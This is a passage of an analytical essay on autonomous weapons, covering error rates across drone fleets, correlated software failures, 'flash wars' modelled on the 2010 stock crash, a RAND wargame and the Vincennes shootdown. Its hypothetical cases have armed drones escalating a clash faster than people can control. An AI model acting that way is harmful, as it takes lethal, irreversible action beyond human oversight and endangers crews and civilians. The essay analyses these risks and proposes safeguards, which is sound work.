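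Real headquarters usually have some other information, and a careful army would keep some of it outside the shared system. In 1979, someone left a training tape in a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and officers at first believed that a Soviet attack was under way. Early-warning radars had detected no missiles, which showed that the alarm was false. If the radar screens had taken their picture from the same computer, officers could not have used them to check the alarm.

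### A squad leader's authority, a thousand times over

The argument compares one machine with one officer, so it leaves out problems that come from the number of machines. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army gives each of 1,000 drones the authority of a squad leader, and that it also has ten human squad leaders. Each drone and each human makes one attack a day. The drones attack the wrong target 1% of the time and the humans 2% of the time. The drones would then make about ten wrong attacks a day, and the humans about one every five days.

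| Invented figures | Ten squad leaders | 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong attacks per day | 0.2 | 10 |

Each drone has the same authority as a squad leader and makes half as many mistakes per attack, but together the drones do 50 times as much harm as the ten squad leaders. To do no more harm than them, the drones would need an error rate of one in 5,000 attacks. Showing with 95% confidence that they had reached that rate would take about 15,000 tests without a mistake.

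The drones do more harm only if the army makes attacks that it would not otherwise have made. If it had to make 1,000 attacks a day in any case, squad leaders would get 20 of them wrong and the drones only 10. Extra attacks seem likely, because an army with 1,000 drones doesn't have to choose its targets carefully, as an army with ten squad leaders does. But the extra attacks might shorten the war, which could save more civilians than the mistakes killed.

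Copies of a program may also fail together when no enemy is trying to fool them. Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a flaw in one weapon's software is probably in all the others of its type. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line, a crossing nobody had thought to test.

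An average of 1% could therefore describe two different fleets of 1,000 drones. In one, about ten drones attack the wrong target every day. In the other, none do for 99 days, and on the hundredth day they all do. The average harm is the same, but a commander could notice the daily mistakes and ground the first fleet after a week, whereas no one would notice the second fleet's failure until it was over.

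An army can reduce these risks by limiting the fleet as well as each drone. It could cap the number of attacks per day, have the drones run different software, or ground them all after a certain number of mistakes. It could also reconsider which commander the drones should be compared with. A thousand squads of nine soldiers would have 9,000 people, close to the size of a division, which a general commands. Whoever launches 1,000 drones, each with a squad leader's authority, is arguably making a general's decision, even if no drone exceeds its own limits.

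### Flash wars

Besides attacking the wrong people, machines on opposite sides could react to each other and escalate a conflict too fast for people to control. Scharre calls this a "flash war".

The name comes from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% within minutes. American regulators concluded that one automated program had sold a large quantity of stock within 20 minutes instead of over several hours, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to the sale and to each other. Others dispute this account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Most analysts agree, though, that the programs at least made the crash worse.

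Something similar could happen between two armed drones on patrol, each with only the authority to defend itself and nearby friendly forces. Suppose one turns to avoid a storm and comes within firing range of the other. The second drone switches on its targeting radar. The first treats this as a sign of hostile intent and fires, and the second drone's companions fire back to protect it. Within a minute, a dozen drones have been shot down, and a missile that missed its target is heading for a ship with a crew of 200.

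An officer could have taken any of these steps in self-defence without asking permission, but might have hesitated, called the other side on the radio or noticed the storm.

Scharre distinguishes three settings for an uncrewed vehicle that has lost contact. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets as well. Scharre suggests that fail-dangerous vehicles might be justified. They would have roughly the self-defence authority of a junior officer, and the drones over the sea needed no more authority than that.

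Stock markets have since adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. Price swings triggered more than 1,000 of these halts on one day in August 2015. In war, no outside authority can halt the fighting this way. Share prices also recovered quickly in 2010, but an attack that sinks a ship can't be undone.

The comparison has limits because programs can trade with each other in a fraction of a second from anywhere, but a missile or a ship has to travel. If two fleets are a day's sailing apart, leaders have time to talk, however fast their computers are. A flash war is most plausible where the weapons are already within range of each other or the attack is a cyberattack.

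### A wargame in the East China Sea

No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes mostly from war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a game set in a future East Asia, in which the United States, China and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous weapons. An account by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move.

China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched. Next, a Chinese AI system sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

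China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank a Japanese cargo ship with nobody aboard. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of the uncrewed ones. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

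According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, misunderstanding seems to matter more than speed. The Americans could not tell what the AI-directed blockade was meant to achieve. The Chinese side may have thought that sinking empty ships and shooting down empty aircraft carried little risk because nobody died, but the other side's response killed a submarine crew.

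RAND concluded that conflicts are least likely to escalate when people make the decisions and machines are in danger, and most likely to escalate when machines make the decisions and people are in danger. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the riskier one. But the safer arrangement also left the initiative with China, which weakens the case for recommending it.

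The players also changed their weapons' settings to show resolve, so a government may do the same in a crisis by giving machines more freedom, whether or not it trusts them. RAND expected that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm things down.

This was one game, and other players might have behaved differently. More recent games have used AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe one about a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, and conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

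### What a captain could do in seven minutes

Disasters can happen without autonomous weapons. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off for Dubai from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter about to attack. They sent radio warnings and got no answer. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

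The captain was acting on ordinary self-defence authority. He told his superior in the region that he intended to fire, and the superior agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. This didn't prevent the attack because the superior was relying on what the ship had reported.

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes case to show the danger of trusting a machine too little. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A fully automatic system might have spared the airliner. The case is a good argument for making better use of machines to identify aircraft, but it doesn't suggest that giving them an officer's level of authority is safe, because a machine with the captain's authority that made the captain's mistake would also have been allowed to fire.

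### Whether asking stops the larger steps

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a machine with a captain's authority might start a skirmish, but it could not bomb an airfield, invade a country or launch a nuclear weapon, because much more senior people make those decisions. On this view, a person could always refuse to let the skirmish become a war.

Some historical cases support the reply. The loss of Flight 655 did not lead to open war between Iran and the United States. Iran took its complaint to the United Nations and accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month. Leaders have also kept false alarms from escalating. In 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American missile launched from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the nuclear briefcase, and he discussed a response with senior commanders before they established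 that the rocket was harmless.

But the reply assumes that the person at the top is as free to refuse after the skirmish as before. In RAND's game, nothing suggests that the submarine sank because a machine had exceeded its orders. Japan and the United States had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable after a series of smaller clashes, which people could have referred upward at every stage. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a similar failure at the highest level. In their fictional history, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after a flash war that nobody can fully explain, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons.

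A war can also escalate with approval from the top. Fiction can illustrate this, though it isn't evidence that it would happen. A president who hears that the enemy has sunk a ship may have ten minutes to decide, with a briefing based on the same software that guided the ship's drones. The president can still refuse to escalate, and many would, but refusing is much harder than it would have been an hour earlier.

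Governments can try to prevent the skirmish. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which countries would share information about military systems that use machine learning. Such information might help an officer recognise that an odd manoeuvre was a fault and not an attack.

A military could also program its drones to withdraw after an exchange of fire and stay away until a person renews their permission. The enemy could exploit this by shooting at the drones to make them leave. That would be a serious problem if they were guarding a carrier, but a small one if they were patrolling empty water.

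Such a rule would give the drones less authority than a ship's captain, who never has to wait for permission while an attacker sinks the ship. Armies let officers defend their units without asking because people would otherwise die, but an attack on a drone with nobody near it threatens only the drone, so the difference is justified.
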